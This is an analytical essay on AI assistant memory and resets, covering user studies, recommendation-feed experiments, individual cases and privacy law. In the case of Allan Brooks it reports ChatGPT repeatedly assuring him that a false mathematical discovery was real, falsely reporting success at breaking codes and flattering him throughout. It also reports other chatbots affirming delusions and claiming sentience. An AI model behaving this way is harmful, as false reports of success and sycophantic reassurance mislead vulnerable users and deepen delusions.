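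Interviews and open-ended surveys are better at finding needs that designers have missed. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 Americans who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted the incidents into 15 categories, which included the usual ones, such as health and money, but also "emotionally vulnerable disclosure" and "negative self-image", which privacy rules seldom list. The teacher's late-night remarks about giving up would fit both. Some people had told the assistant more than they intended because they were distressed, short of sleep or drunk. The survey can't show how common the wish to have something forgotten is, because only people who had felt it could take part.

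People may not want an assistant to announce each use of memory. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, includes a role-play user whose character silently put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating a gesture from earlier in the story. A notice saying "based on your saved memories" would have ruined the scene. The study also treats a user's attempt to restart a conversation as a sign of how much they expect the companion to remember. This is a sensible rule for companions, because someone who starts again after a quarrel may not want the character to mention it.

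### What ChatGPT saved without a request

Records of what an assistant has stored are harder to collect than opinions, because companies hold them. European data-protection law entitles people to a copy of their own data, and Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this right to study ChatGPT in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. They recruited 80 regular users, nearly all in Europe or the United States, who obtained and donated their chat histories.

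Under ChatGPT's older system of saved memories, each new memory left a trace in the history. The researchers found 2,050 of these traces, belonging to 65 of the 80 people. They searched the message before each one for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". Only 84 of the memories, or 4%, followed an explicit request, and ChatGPT created the rest without one.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same result from a much larger collection. They studied 7,051 memories from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and their search for requests allowed for typing errors and several languages. About 95% of the memories were saved without a request from the user. The agreement between two different samples is good evidence that users rarely decide what goes into the list. It doesn't show that they objected to the memories they hadn't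 requested, and OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may save useful details on its own.

How much of this was sensitive depends on the definition. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label each memory according to European law:

| What the memory contained | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Personal data, such as a name or an economic circumstance | 28% |
| Special-category data, such as health or religion | 7% |
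| Psychological information, such as a desire, belief or emotion | 52% |

About 7% of the memories contained special-category data, the legal category for sensitive data. The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) instead gives 28% as the share with "sensitive" personal data. The labels are approximate, since GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on the legal categories. Although special-category memories were a small share of the total, more than half of the participants had at least one, and 35% had one about their health.

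Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of their memories contained health information, but most of these recorded an age, gender or occupation that the classifier linked to health. The classifier rated 82% of all the memories as posing no privacy risk, so it must have rated more than half of the "health" memories that way. It put 3.6% in the two highest risk groups, which included diagnoses combined with the name of a hospital or doctor.

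The psychological memories matter more for the quality of advice. Dash and colleagues quote one in which a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions", which is very close to the invented statement about the teacher. Nearly three quarters of the psychological memories recorded desires, such as goals and preferences, which an assistant can use well, but a recorded fear is more likely to slant its advice.

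To find out how many memories were inferences, the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare each one with what the user had written up to then. It judged that 77% stated or paraphrased the user's words, 14% followed logically from them, and 9% had weak support or none. For example, a request for "bands like Nirvana" had become a note that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the 9% probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. The 65 people averaged about 32 memories each, so at these rates a list of that length would contain four or five inferences and about three statements with little or no visible support.

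That is a fairly accurate record of what people typed, but it can still describe them poorly. Zaman and Hoque point out that a question about a passing symptom can turn into a note that the user has the symptom, with nothing to show that it was temporary. The histories in both studies contain what ChatGPT saved but not what the user later deleted from the settings page. Both studies also describe the older list, whereas ChatGPT's synthesised memory has no separate entry for each fact, so researchers can't repeat the count in the same way.

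### How many people find the controls

Xu and colleagues watched 15 participants try to remove information from a chat app that already contained 12 saved memories and 8 old conversations. Each participant sent a prepared message based on their own experience. The researchers then asked them to assume that they didn't want the information kept, and let them do whatever they thought appropriate.

Only three of the fifteen participants found the page for managing memories. Seven typed a request asking the assistant to forget, which is the method that failed in Ohrimenko's demonstrations, and two deleted the conversation. All fifteen used AI at least weekly and had wanted an assistant to forget something before. One of the seven asked the assistant to forget a phone number, then tested it by asking for the number. The assistant replied that it didn't remember, but the number was still visible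 further up the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it."

These figures can go into the extension of Horvitz's rule, in which *d* is the probability that a user notices a wrong adaptation and undoes it. With *d* = 3/15 = 0.2, the threshold for adapting without asking is

(4 − 3 × 0.2) / (5 − 3 × 0.2) = 3.4 / 4.4 ≈ 0.77

compared with 0.8 if nobody ever undoes anything. Fifteen people are too few to fix *d* precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%. But even at 48% the threshold is 0.72. The real value of *d* is probably lower than the experiment suggests, since the researchers had told the participants that there was something to remove.

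People use controls more when they can see them. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), ten participants completed tasks with a chatbot whose memory switch and training opt-out were behind the profile icon, as in ChatGPT. Nobody looked for either. When a privacy panel displayed the same two controls, eight people explored them and five used at least one. The panel was new to them and the sessions were about privacy, so the effect would probably shrink with daily use, but it was large for such a small change to the interface.

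Larger studies have had to rely on what people say they have done. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each person rated four of nine controls and said whether they had used them in such conversations. Of those asked about each control, 46% said they had deleted a conversation, 25% had deleted their account and data, and 14% had opted out of model training. The survey also covered a memory switch, but the paper doesn't report how many people had used one. The participants had more to hide than most users, so these rates are probably higher than in the general public.

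Smaller studies show the same preference for deleting chats over changing settings. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Fourteen had deleted their conversations or said they would, while three had used the privacy and security settings. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), three students said they used temporary chats to protect their privacy in ChatGPT, and two said they removed old chats. Switching memory off came up only after the students had tried the researchers' privacy tool.

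This habit is awkward because deleting a chat can now leave the memories from it in place. Companies could help by asking users who delete a chat whether they also want to delete what the assistant learned from it.

Kwesi and colleagues found that people were less willing to use a chatbot with a memory switch than one with an option to delete conversations. The odds of a higher willingness rating were 60% lower with the switch. Participants expected the chatbot to be about equally helpful with either control. One reason to prefer deletion is that it can preserve continuity, which many participants valued. One compared a chatbot without memory to seeing a new therapist every time. They wanted to remove particular things and keep the rest more than they wanted a full reset.

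### Resets in recommendation feeds

Testing whether a control works requires comparing what people receive after using it with what they would have received otherwise. Surveys of what people say they want and records of their habits can't show this. Social media has a longer record of such tests than AI assistants do, because its recommendation feeds build profiles from what people watch, and several let users object.

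In March 2023, TikTok introduced a refresh that shows people their main feed as though they had just signed up. Instagram announced a reset of recommendations in November 2024. After a refresh or reset, the app starts learning again from what the person watches next, much as Office's menus kept adapting after a reset.

The more informative tests concern YouTube's smaller controls. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, studied these in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). Its 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting recommended videos. The extension assigned each volunteer to a group at random. Pressing the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback in each of four groups, and nothing in a control group. Mozilla then used a model trained on human judgements to estimate, from more than 567 million recommendations, how often later recommendations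 resembled the rejected videos.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

For every 100 unwanted recommendations in the control group, people who used the best control still got 57, and people who used the worst got 89.

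A later audit reached a very different conclusion about one of the same buttons. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Liu, Wu and Resnick had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then tested ways to remove that topic from the recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page. It had little effect on the recommendations next to a video.

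Both results can be right. The automated accounts only pressed one button repeatedly, while Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube normally and could undo the effect of their own feedback by watching something similar. The measures also differed, since one study tracked a single topic on the home page and the other looked for videos similar to one that had been rejected. An assistant's reset needs both kinds of test, the first to show what it can do for a persistent user and the second to show what people usually get from it. The test with the tortoise called Bartholomew is of the first kind, so an assistant could pass it and still rebuild much the same profile for someone who keeps having the same conversations.

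Liu, Wu and Resnick also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% didn't know there was a "Not interested" button, the control that worked best in the audit.

### Why satisfaction is no evidence that a reset works

In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues tested what happens when people can't easily tell whether a control works. In an interview study and an online study, they gave people an experimental social media feed with settings for choosing what appeared in it. The settings worked for some people and had only random effects for others. They acted as placebos, in that people were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did something unexpected, people often blamed themselves.

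A little probability shows what this means for a reset. Let *W* be the claim that the reset works and *S* the observation that users are satisfied with it. Then

odds of *W* after seeing *S* = odds of *W* before × *P*(*S* | *W*) / *P*(*S* | not *W*)

If 70% of users would be satisfied with a working reset and 70% would be satisfied with a broken one, a company can't use a satisfaction survey to tell whether its reset works, however many people it surveys.

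An assistant's reset is the sort of control that could produce this effect, because users press a button, see a confirmation and then get a differently worded answer, which they would have got anyway. In Kwesi and colleagues' survey, 34% doubted that privacy controls would work as promised, while 33% said the controls would help them to be more open. Forty people said both. If the control doesn't work, people who become more open because of it are worse off than if it had never existed.

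The same caution applies to ratings of new designs. Xu and colleagues built FENCE, a system that lets people choose categories such as health or negative self-image and keeps conversations in those categories out of memory. Twelve of their 15 participants found its memory easier to understand than the ordinary controls, and the median trust rating rose from 3 to 4. A banner told participants when the system had protected a conversation. But FENCE relies on a small language model to recognise the categories, and in a separate test that model found only about 82% of the cases that human coders had marked. FENCE would therefore sometimes let a protected subject into memory, and people would trust the banner just as much until they noticed that one was missing. The ratings can't establish that FENCE deserves this trust, though it may well.

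A successful reset can lower users' satisfaction. CJR describes a study in *Science* in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the same model again. If the teacher's profile has made the assistant too agreeable, a successful reset will make its answers less pleasant, and the teacher may conclude that something has broken.

Some users already want better evidence than their own impressions. A participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) said that a company's promise to delete temporary chats would be far more convincing if a watchdog had verified it. Outside auditors have begun to examine deletion. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants, distinguishes memories that people can delete in the settings from "internal memory", which they can't.

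An assistant's maker could copy Mozilla's design by asking for volunteers who want a reset. It would carry out the reset immediately for a random half and a week later for the others, but show everyone the same confirmation on the first day. Comparing the assistant's answers to the two groups during that week would show what the reset changes, and comparing the groups' ratings would show how much of their satisfaction comes from pressing the button rather than from the reset itself. The maker would have to tell volunteers about the possible delay beforehand, because some people press reset when they urgently need a record deleted.

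## Individual cases in which memory misled, or a fresh start helped or harmed

Surveys and audits rarely show how a particular stored fact gets into an answer. A few users have described this in detail. Most of them work with AI and noticed things other people might have missed.

### A sign that nobody asked for

Soon after ChatGPT began to draw on past chats in April 2025, Willison uploaded a photo of his dog Cleo and asked ChatGPT to add a pelican costume. The new picture had the costume, but also a large blue sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it suited the setting and that he had previously mentioned being in Half Moon Bay. He told it to remove the sign and got the picture he wanted.

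A model's explanation of its own output is also generated text, so it can be wrong. But this explanation is very probably right, because the profile Willison later extracted placed him in Half Moon Bay, citing chats about restaurants, local elections and pelicans.

The same fact also spoiled an experiment. Willison had given one of ChatGPT's models an ambiguous photo of his neighbourhood to see whether it could work out the location. He then realised that it could tell from earlier chats where he lived, so he had to run the test again. The model might have managed without the profile, but he couldn't tell from the first run. Nothing in the answer looked odd, and he caught the problem only because he knew about the new feature.

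Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* describes a reporter who asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on what it remembered. ChatGPT added a wedding ring, though the reporter was no longer married. An outdated memory could explain this, but so could a general tendency to draw adults with wedding rings.

Memory's influence on written advice is harder to spot. Taylor (2026), in *Why I Turned Off ChatGPT's Memory*, switched memory back on while writing the article and at first noticed no major problems. When he asked for help with barbecue ribs, ChatGPT offered "Hoboken Dinner Upgrade Ideas", after the city he had just moved to, and recommended a corn bread mix from Trader Joe's, where he shopped. He couldn't tell whether the advice was good for ribs or just suited his address. He wondered how many other slanted answers he had missed that week, and switched memory off again.

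### Does a failed attempt follow the user?

When a model gets stuck on a piece of code, Willison opens a new chat to get rid of the failed attempts, and he also worried that memory would bring them along. In September 2025, he noted in *9 posts tagged “llm-memory”* a reassuring finding from Shlok Khemani's reverse engineering. The record of recent conversations that ChatGPT put into its prompts contained only the user's messages, so the assistant's bad code would mostly be left out.

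This is only partly reassuring, because a user's own messages can contain pasted code or a mistaken theory about the bug. Leaving out the assistant's replies also removes its corrections, which is how the memory systems tested by Bensal and colleagues preserved users' misconceptions. So the design helps a programmer when the assistant was wrong but may do harm when the mistake was the user's. OpenAI has since replaced the 2025 system that used this design.

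### A forgotten rule

Users can mislead an assistant with their own instructions. Taylor put a Kanye West quotation about making things "as dope as possible" into his custom instructions, hoping for less generic answers. ChatGPT then applied it to marketing plans, error messages and a collapsible section of a web page. The cause was easy for him to see because the word "dope" kept appearing.

Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes a rule that left no such trace. He had told the AI tool that gathers research for him to bring only peer-reviewed work, which seemed responsible at the time. Much of the most useful material on AI and education then began to appear as preprints and as white papers from AI companies, and for months one line in his memory file kept it from him. There was no error message, because the tool was doing what he had asked. The only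 clue was that colleagues kept emailing him papers it should have found. He was flattered and took the emails as a sign that he was well connected, until he thought to read the file.

Clearing only the inferred parts of a profile would not have helped either man. Even an unpersonalised search would have revealed Illingworth's problem only if it also left out his standing rule and he compared the two lists of results. He mentions a question that gets a tool to state its rules, but writes that it would not have found this one. Reading the stored text revealed it, and he then needed to change only one line. A tool could make such rules easier to catch by reporting how many results each one removed.

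Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin, who recalls that the team behind memory in Microsoft's Bing first planned to let users see and edit their profiles. People objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", so the team hid the profiles. This spared users the insult but also prevented them from disputing such entries.

### Three weeks with a false discovery

On May 6, 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. Within days he believed he had found a new mathematics, in which numbers change over time, that could break the encryption protecting payments and communications. He wrote to warn security agencies in Canada and the United States.

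DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, draws on Brooks's full chat history. He wrote about 90,000 words across 300 hours, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He asked more than 50 times whether any of it was real, and each time ChatGPT assured him it was. When its attempts to break codes made little progress, it falsely reported success.

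Brooks later sued OpenAI. His lawyers allege in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) that ChatGPT used memories from earlier conversations to keep him engaged, and that his delusions "coincided" with the release of the improved memory. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the *Times*, also thought memory across chats might make such spirals worse.

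The dates make it unlikely that this feature started the delusion. OpenAI offered it only to paying customers at the time, and free users got a lighter version from June 3. Brooks was on the free plan until about May 8, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026). By then he was already obsessed. ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil" 36 messages after his first question about pi, and around midnight that day it told him he was not even remotely crazy. Free users already had the older list of saved memories, so ChatGPT may have had some about him, but it probably couldn't draw on his whole chat history.

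After Brooks upgraded, the model could draw on his earlier chats. This may have mattered, because the million words were spread over several chats, and the false discovery kept coming up when he opened new ones. Memory might have carried it from one chat to the next, but Brooks could also have done so himself by continuing to write about it. The published accounts don't show which memories reached the model, so they don't establish whether memory played a part.

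There is better evidence that the conversation alone was enough. The *Times* reporters gave excerpts from it to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which had any memory of Brooks, and asked for the next reply. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation the excerpt came from. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, they confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

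Each excerpt contained fewer than 20 messages, so the models went wrong even without a very long transcript. Length probably still contributed. Toner thinks longer interactions are more likely to go wrong, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in long chats (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). But the test suggests that the content of the earlier messages matters a great deal, and that long chats are dangerous partly because they can contain more of these messages.

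ChatGPT was also unusually flattering that spring. OpenAI had withdrawn an especially sycophantic update about a week before Brooks asked about pi. In an explanation that Willison quotes, the company wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran OpenAI's safety tools on one of Brooks's chats, which had more than 200 messages. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91%.

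### Asking a second assistant

Brooks had begun to doubt the discovery before another chatbot helped him. He told NPR that his doubts started when the experts he contacted didn't reply (Michigan Public, *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other*, 2026).

Brooks's first attempt to check the theory with Gemini failed. Milton reports that Gemini said Brooks would be a modern-day Einstein if the theory were viable. On May 24 he opened a new Gemini chat, described the work as a hypothetical case, and asked for the odds that it was wrong. Gemini put the chance of a real discovery at close to zero. For half an hour he passed replies between Gemini and ChatGPT, until ChatGPT conceded that none of it was real.

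The *Times* reporters concluded that Gemini recognised the delusion because it received the whole scenario in a single message rather than piece by piece. This explanation is good but incomplete, since the first Gemini check had also come from outside the ChatGPT conversation. Brooks realised that his original prompts had been leading. A second assistant is therefore most useful when the user gives it neither the first assistant's conclusions nor a question that assumes they are right. Pasting in the old conversation could reproduce the problem, as it did in the reporters' own test.

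Gemini's success also doesn't prove it was the better model. An unpersonalised ChatGPT chat with the same neutral question might have worked too, but the reporters tested only Claude and Gemini.

Adler recommends that companies nudge users to end long sessions and start fresh ones, according to Nolan. If memory is on, the new chat should be unpersonalised, or memory may carry the old story into it. OpenAI's support staff advised Brooks about his personalisation settings after he reported what had happened. Adler thought this advice missed the problem, and the evidence from the excerpts supports him, because changing those settings would not have affected a chat that was already open.

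A fresh chat also fails if the user rebuilds the old one from saved text, which a reset can't delete. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another. The chatbot eventually told the user that they had built a kind of consciousness.

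Other people can sometimes help where another chatbot wouldn't. A man in New York state who goes by his middle name, James, had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. He recognised his own situation a few paragraphs into the newspaper's article about Brooks. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that OpenAI introduced memory across chats during James's twelve weeks of conversations, and that encountering the feature fed his beliefs. Someone who doesn't know the feature exists may well think a chatbot that suddenly remembers them has a mind, which is a reason to announce memory clearly.

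### From cases to rates

Willison needed only one picture to establish that a stored home town can affect an unrelated request. No collection of published cases can show how often this happens. If *N* people use a product, a share *r* of them suffer some harm, and a share *q* of those people notice and go public, then

published cases = *N* · *r* · *q*

The left side alone doesn't give *r*. Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of people who fell into delusions after long chats. If one affected person in 100 had gone public, there would be 1,700 such people, and if one in 10,000 had, there would be 170,000. *q* must also vary a great deal between kinds of harm, because anyone can see a blue sign in a picture, but Illingworth could easily never have found his missing papers.

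Larger collections of chats have the same limitation if people contribute to them because something went wrong. Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, and excluded logs without signs of delusion. Messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient were much more common in long conversations. Long chats might encourage such claims, or the claims might keep people talking.

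By OpenAI's estimate, about 7 in every 10,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week may be showing signs of psychosis or mania, which Michigan Public converts to some 560,000 of 800 million people. But many of them might have had these symptoms without ever using a chatbot, and the estimate doesn't measure the effect of memory. The causes are hard to separate even in a single case. Brooks used cannabis heavily during the three weeks. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his chats saw signs of a manic episode, while his own therapist did not think he had been psychotic.

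### When losing the memory does the harm

Some users would be worse off after a reset. Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads work on personalisation at OpenAI, told Axios that she had asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT added a fifth because of laboratory results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. Kaplan has an interest in promoting ChatGPT's memory, but it is plausible that earlier results could improve later advice in this way. If she had just reset her profile, she would have had to remember that those results mattered.

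When OpenAI announced its memory feature in 2024, it said one purpose was to spare people this sort of repetition. Repeating a preferred format for meeting notes is only tedious, but describing an assault or a bereavement again can be painful, and a person who can't face it may settle for worse advice. Pausing memory or deleting a single item is much safer for people in this position than a full reset.

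A company can also take away a familiar assistant without touching its memory. Milton reports that members of a Reddit group for people with AI partners held virtual funerals for those partners before OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025. Milton treats the members' anger as evidence that the new model was less sycophantic. Milton may be right, but their grief could still be real. A saved profile would have preserved what the assistant knew about them, but not the way the old model wrote. They complained that they had no choice, which supports letting users decide whether to start again.

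In the worst of these cases, Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe that he had met a conscious being inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed her. This belief contributed to a crisis in which he told ChatGPT that he planned to provoke the police into shooting him. According to Nolan, he reportedly charged at officers with a knife that same day, in April 2025, and they shot him dead. Because he was ill, we can't know what a different product would have changed, but companies should expect a few users to react to a deletion as if someone had died.

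People who delete an assistant by choice can lose something too. Joe Alary, another Ontario man whom Milton interviewed, spent months and more than $25,000 on an AI companion he called AImee. When he realised the project was worthless, he deleted all her files, sat on the floor and wept. Brooks kept his chats, which gave him evidence for his lawsuit and let reporters and researchers work out what had happened to him. A user who wants to clear everything after a bad experience is therefore better off exporting a copy first.

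## Legal rights to erase a profile, and records a user cannot reset

A company can change its reset feature at any time, but it can't take away its users' legal rights. European Union law gives people some rights over their profiles that no settings page offers. But a court can also order a company to keep data that users have deleted. Companies also keep some records for safety, and users can't opt out of this.

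A reset may give a user any of three powers: to stop a company from using a record in its answers, to have the record deleted, or to find out what the company still holds. Pausing memory only stops the company from using the record. A user who has it deleted but can't find out what remains has to trust the company that the deletion worked.

### What European users can demand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Six of its rights are relevant to an assistant's profile of a user.

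| Right | What the user can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of the data, with its purposes, recipients and storage period | The copy must not harm other people's rights |
| Correction (Article 16) | A correction, or an added statement if the data are incomplete | A judgement is hard to prove inaccurate |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion, for example after withdrawing consent | The company may keep data for legal duties or legal claims |
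| Restriction (Article 18) | Storage without most other uses, for example while the company checks a disputed fact | It is usually temporary |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to profiling that the company justifies by its own "legitimate interests" | The company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds |
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Protection from fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Advice that the user can ignore is rarely such a decision |

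Companies normally have one month to answer a request, and can take two more if it is complex.

The strength of a user's right to erasure depends on the company's legal reason for holding the profile. If the reason is consent, the user can withdraw it at any time, and the company must then delete the data unless it has another legal ground. Google bases Gemini's memory on consent in the EU and UK, so users there have a strong right to erasure. If a company relies on its legitimate interests, the user has to object, and the company can contest the objection. If it claims to need the profile to fulfil its contract with the user, Article 21 of the GDPR gives no general right to object, and the user would have to show that the data are no longer necessary.

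The GDPR almost certainly covers inferred traits. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data include opinions and assessments about a person, so the examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data. An assistant's stored judgement that a teacher gives up when things become difficult is much the same kind of information. The teacher could ask for a copy of it and, depending on the legal ground, have it erased.

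Correcting it would be harder, because a company can check whether an address is wrong, but whether someone gives up easily is partly a matter of opinion. The right to add a statement is more useful here, since the teacher could at least put their own side on record. The assistant might still give that statement no weight.

The GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data don't help much either, because they cover categories such as health, religion and political opinions, but not a fear of failure. Most of the psychological information that Dash and colleagues found in ChatGPT's saved memories would therefore get only ordinary protection.

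Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has examined AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. According to SCL's *ICO issues report on agentic AI*, the regulator's concerns include unintended inferences about sensitive matters and systems so complex that people find it harder to use their rights. The ICO also planned to update its guidance on profiling and automated decisions, starting with consultations in 2026.

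Some legal scholars would add the EU's cookie rules. *Memory as cookies?* considers whether these should apply to AI memory on a user's own device. They generally require a company to get consent before storing or reading information there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. The rules would fit poorly with the user profiles in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are mostly stored on the companies' servers.

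### The right to ask may become weaker

The right of access has helped some people more than the right to erasure, because it produces evidence. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes six Uber drivers who asked for their data and for information on how the company's systems matched, priced and rated them. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and a rival, Ola, to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of their automated decisions. In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber for deactivating their accounts over suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown that a human was meaningfully involved in the decision.

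The European Commission proposed changes to these rights in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, a company could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. For the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to four past workplace cases, including those of the drivers. Turki reports that they concluded workers would find it harder to get the evidence they needed.

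The same change could affect users of assistants. Someone who suspects that a chatbot reinforced their delusions might request their data in order to sue, and the company could call that an abuse. The change could also hinder research that relies on donated chat histories, such as Dash and colleagues' study. An official opinion on the proposal, summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, supports a clearer definition of abuse but recommends tying it to abusive intention. That would be a better rule, because wanting evidence for a fair claim isn't abusive.

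The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the new text would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The change would matter little for ordinary chatbot advice, but more if an employer or lender used an assistant's profile to make decisions about people.

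The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that it keeps the existing definition of personal data, so inferred traits should remain covered. But *AI*, a critique by Max Schrems's privacy group noyb, argues that a new Article 88bis would treat almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" as a legitimate interest. If noyb is right, a company would seldom need consent for an assistant's memory, and users would have to object instead of simply withdrawing consent. The article refers to the right to object, but noyb doesn't consider this a real safeguard because that right already applies. In mid-November the Parliament was still discussing the package, and none of these changes to the GDPR was law yet.

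### Feeds without profiling, and tags that users can delete

Under Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must offer at least one version of each recommendation system that isn't based on profiling. Article 27 requires platforms that offer such a choice to make it easy to reach from where the recommendations appear. This is close to a legal version of Gemini's "Try without personalization", but it only stops the company from using the profile for recommendations, and the company can still keep it.

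It is unclear how much this helps users of AI assistants. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI reported about 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU, well over the threshold, and the European Commission was considering whether the Act's stricter rules should apply. Even if they do, lawyers could argue about which answers count as recommendations. A ranked list of hotels looks like a recommendation, but advice about leaving a job might not count.

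Article 17 of China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, requires companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations and select or delete the tags that describe their personal characteristics. Of these laws, this comes closest to giving users a right to delete a single inferred judgement. The rules define recommendation broadly enough to include algorithms that generate content, so they may cover AI assistants. But the regulators wrote them with tags in mind, and an assistant's synthesised profile of a user may have no tags to delete.

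In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would let users delete chat records and other interaction data, and let guardians request deletion of a child's data. But it would also require companies to make new judgements about users' state of mind, by assessing their emotions and their dependence on the service. Companies would also need to have a person take over a conversation when a user talks of suicide.

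### What regulators have found so far

Regulators have published little about assistant memory. The closest ruling appears to be the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). Four privacy authorities examined the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models behind ChatGPT, so their findings mostly concern training data, but several are relevant to resets.

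They found that ChatGPT's export tool did not always give users all the personal information OpenAI held about them, and that the exported data wasn't easy enough to read. Users could ask for more, but OpenAI had not made that option easy to find. An export is therefore an unreliable way to confirm that a reset has worked.

OpenAI also told the authorities that it couldn't currently remove a person's information from a trained model. It instead filtered the information out of future training and put it on a blocklist, which keeps it out of answers but doesn't delete it from the model. The company has to keep a record of the information to block it.

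According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, OpenAI has since adopted formal retention policies and promised further improvements to access. European enforcement has been less successful. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI over ChatGPT in late 2024, but a court later overturned the decision. The Cross-Border Data Forum calls the fine the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe covering the period when companies first released generative AI to the public.

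### Safety notes that outlast a reset

Turning off ChatGPT's memory doesn't stop every use of earlier chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which currently focus on suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

A model trained for safety reasoning writes the safety notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT might then refuse to give certain details, try to calm the situation, or direct the user towards help. This can happen even in an unpersonalised temporary chat. A model that would ordinarily receive [*q*] might in rare cases receive something like [*S* ‖ *q*], where *S* is the safety notes.

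There is a strong argument for keeping some records that a user cannot reset. Suppose someone writes on Monday that they want to die, and on Thursday opens a new chat and asks about the dangers of a common painkiller. The second question looks harmless by itself. A person planning to attack someone could also spread their questions over several chats, and a complete reset would let them remove the warning signs whenever they liked.

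OpenAI tested the system on conversations designed to resemble high-risk cases. When the signs were spread across several chats, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and 52% in those involving harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If these are relative improvements, 39% could mean a rise from 50% to 69.5%, or from 20% to about 28%. In ordinary chats, people had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes.

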